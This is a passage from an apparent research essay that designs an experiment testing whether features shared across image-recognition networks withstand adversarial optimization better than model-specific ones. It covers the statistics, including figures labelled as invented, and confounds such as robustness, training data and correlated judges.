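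| Specific | A patch of lawn that one network relies on | A fine pattern that only one network detects |

The third step requires first rescaling each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary photographs. Goh's formula, applied to the gradient, then implies that an attack with a small ℓ∞ budget moves the feature, in standard deviations, by about the budget times the gradient's ℓ1 norm (the sum of its entries' absolute values). If the shared features had smaller gradients, the search would raise them less in the same number of steps, and fewer spurious inputs might appear for that reason alone. Both features in a pair have to come from the same robustness group. A robust feature needs a small gradient relative to its spread, so matching robust features with non-robust ones on gradient size would remove much of the difference the experiment is meant to preserve.

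Gradients change as the search alters the image, so equal effort may still raise the two features by different amounts. A second version should therefore run each search until its feature reaches the same level, such as a value higher than in 99% of ordinary dog photographs. Repeating both versions at several perturbation budgets also helps, because at 8/255 people will hardly ever see a dog whichever feature the search raises, and a difference could only appear at larger budgets.

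The search should run without any extra term that rewards natural-looking pictures, because that term can supply some of the naturalness the experiment is meant to measure. Thasarathan and colleagues used such a term when they optimized inputs for a shared entry (coordinated activation maximization), and got recognizable curves, keypads and other objects. This is useful for seeing what an entry responds to. For example, for an entry that fired on brown grass in photographs, some networks' optimized pictures also contained birds.

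People should be able to answer "none of these". Feather and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among 16 categories inflates performance, because people may still be able to rule some out even when a picture is severely distorted. The test should also include the starting pictures, to show how often people report a dog when nobody has tried to add one.

### An invented result

Suppose the experiment produces 200 inputs per arm. People find a dog in 60 of the inputs optimized for shared features and in 40 of those optimized for specific ones, or 30% and 20%. These figures are invented. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

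$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}}=0.043$$

or 4.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 18.4 points, so the data favour shared features but are compatible with a very small advantage. Even in the better arm, 70% of the inputs are spurious.

This calculation treats the 200 inputs as independent. If they come from only ten features, with 20 inputs each, the results for the same feature will probably be correlated. A correlation of 0.1 would multiply the standard error by √(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 1.7, raising it to 7.3 points, and the interval would then include zero. It would be much better to spread the inputs across many features, with a few inputs for each.

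Robustness could also produce the whole difference if someone skips the second sorting step and, say, three quarters of the shared features are robust but only a quarter of the model-specific ones are.

| | Share of inputs, shared arm | Share of inputs, specific arm | People find a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 75% | 25% | 35% |
| Non-robust features | 25% | 75% | 15% |
| Overall result | 30% | 20% | |

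Whether a feature is shared makes no difference here. The shared arm does better only because it contains more robust features, and its advantage would disappear if all four groups had the same number of features.

Balanced groups also make it possible to test whether sharing helps robust features more than non-robust ones, but this takes more data. With 100 inputs in each of the four groups and rates like those in the example, the standard error is still 4.3 points for the overall effect of sharing, but 8.6 points for the difference between its effects on robust and non-robust features. Reducing the second error to 4.3 points would take four times as many inputs.

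### Other ways to get a misleading answer

#### Common training data

Six of the nine networks listed in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet, so some of the neurons they share may reflect that dataset. Thasarathan and colleagues used networks with more varied training, but fitted their dictionary on ImageNet images. In an experiment on convergence, a feature should count as shared only if it appears in networks trained on separate sources of data. The held-out judges would need to be trained on yet another source.

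#### Averaged gradients

The main comparison should optimize one network's version of each feature, whether shared or model-specific. Shared features could instead be optimized with an ensemble attack on several networks, but averaging the networks' gradients can itself make the resulting image more recognizable. A model-specific feature exists in only one network and can't get this benefit, so the averaging might explain any better result for the shared features. A second comparison could use five networks for the shared features and, for the specific ones, average the gradient over five slightly shifted or noisy copies of the image. Both kinds of feature would then get the same number of gradients per step, though the two kinds of averaging would still not be identical.

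#### High-variance features

Methods for finding shared features tend to select prominent ones. Thasarathan and colleagues call an entry important if it contributes a lot to the rebuilt activations, which they measure by its energy,

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}\left[Z_k\right]D_k\right\|_2^2$$

where Z_k is the entry's value and D_k the direction the decoder adds for it. Energy and the number of co-firings had a correlation of 0.63 across all entries, and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, though, since an entry that fires often will tend to have both a higher average value and more chances to co-fire.

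A feature can seem more robust because it varies more across ordinary pictures. Suppose two features have gradients with an ℓ1 norm of 10 before rescaling, so an attack of 8/255 moves each by about 0.31. If their standard deviations on ordinary pictures are 0.5 and 0.1, the first moves by 0.6 standard deviations and the second by 3.1. Choosing high-variance features for the shared arm would therefore tend to fill it with robust ones. Matching pairs on the rescaled gradient corrects for this at the starting picture, but the paired features should also have similar energy and be active about equally often.

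#### Judges that share the error

Held-out models cost less to use than human judges, and in Feather and colleagues' experiments they predicted human recognition well. They are least reliable for the shared arm, because a model that has the same feature will respond to the same spurious inputs. Suppose the models recognize a dog in 60% of the images in the shared arm and 25% in the specific arm, while people recognize one in 30% and 20%. The models' answers would show an advantage of 35 points for the shared arm, and people's answers only 10. Using models trained under a different paradigm makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out, so people's answers should decide the result. The difference between the model and human results is also worth reporting, since it estimates how much of the models' agreement is shared error.

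### What the results would mean

| Result, with people as judges | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Shared features do better in both robustness groups | Convergence is evidence of safety beyond what robustness tests provide |
| Shared features do better only before the robustness groups are balanced | Robustness explains the advantage |
| Shared features do better only among robust features | Convergence is useful as a second filter, after a test of robustness |
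| No difference, with a narrow confidence interval | Convergence adds little protection at the strengths tested |
| Specific features do better | Networks may converge on cues that are easy to compute and easy to fake |
| Held-out models favour shared features but people don't | The models share an error, and agreement among them is a poor safety check |

The fifth result is less surprising if David Wu is right about how Go programs count liberties. On his account, several programs converged on an easier but incorrect method, so a program that had learned the correct count would have been both unusual and harder to beat.

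Any advantage for shared features would also need to be checked under stronger optimization. Suppose that after 1,000 steps, people find dogs in 30% of the inputs optimized for shared features and 20% of those optimized for model-specific features, but after 100,000 steps they find dogs in only 5% of both. Convergence across models would then have only delayed the failure. If the rate for shared features instead stayed at 30% while the rate for model-specific features kept falling, that would be much better evidence that common concepts can withstand optimization, though most of the inputs would still be spurious.
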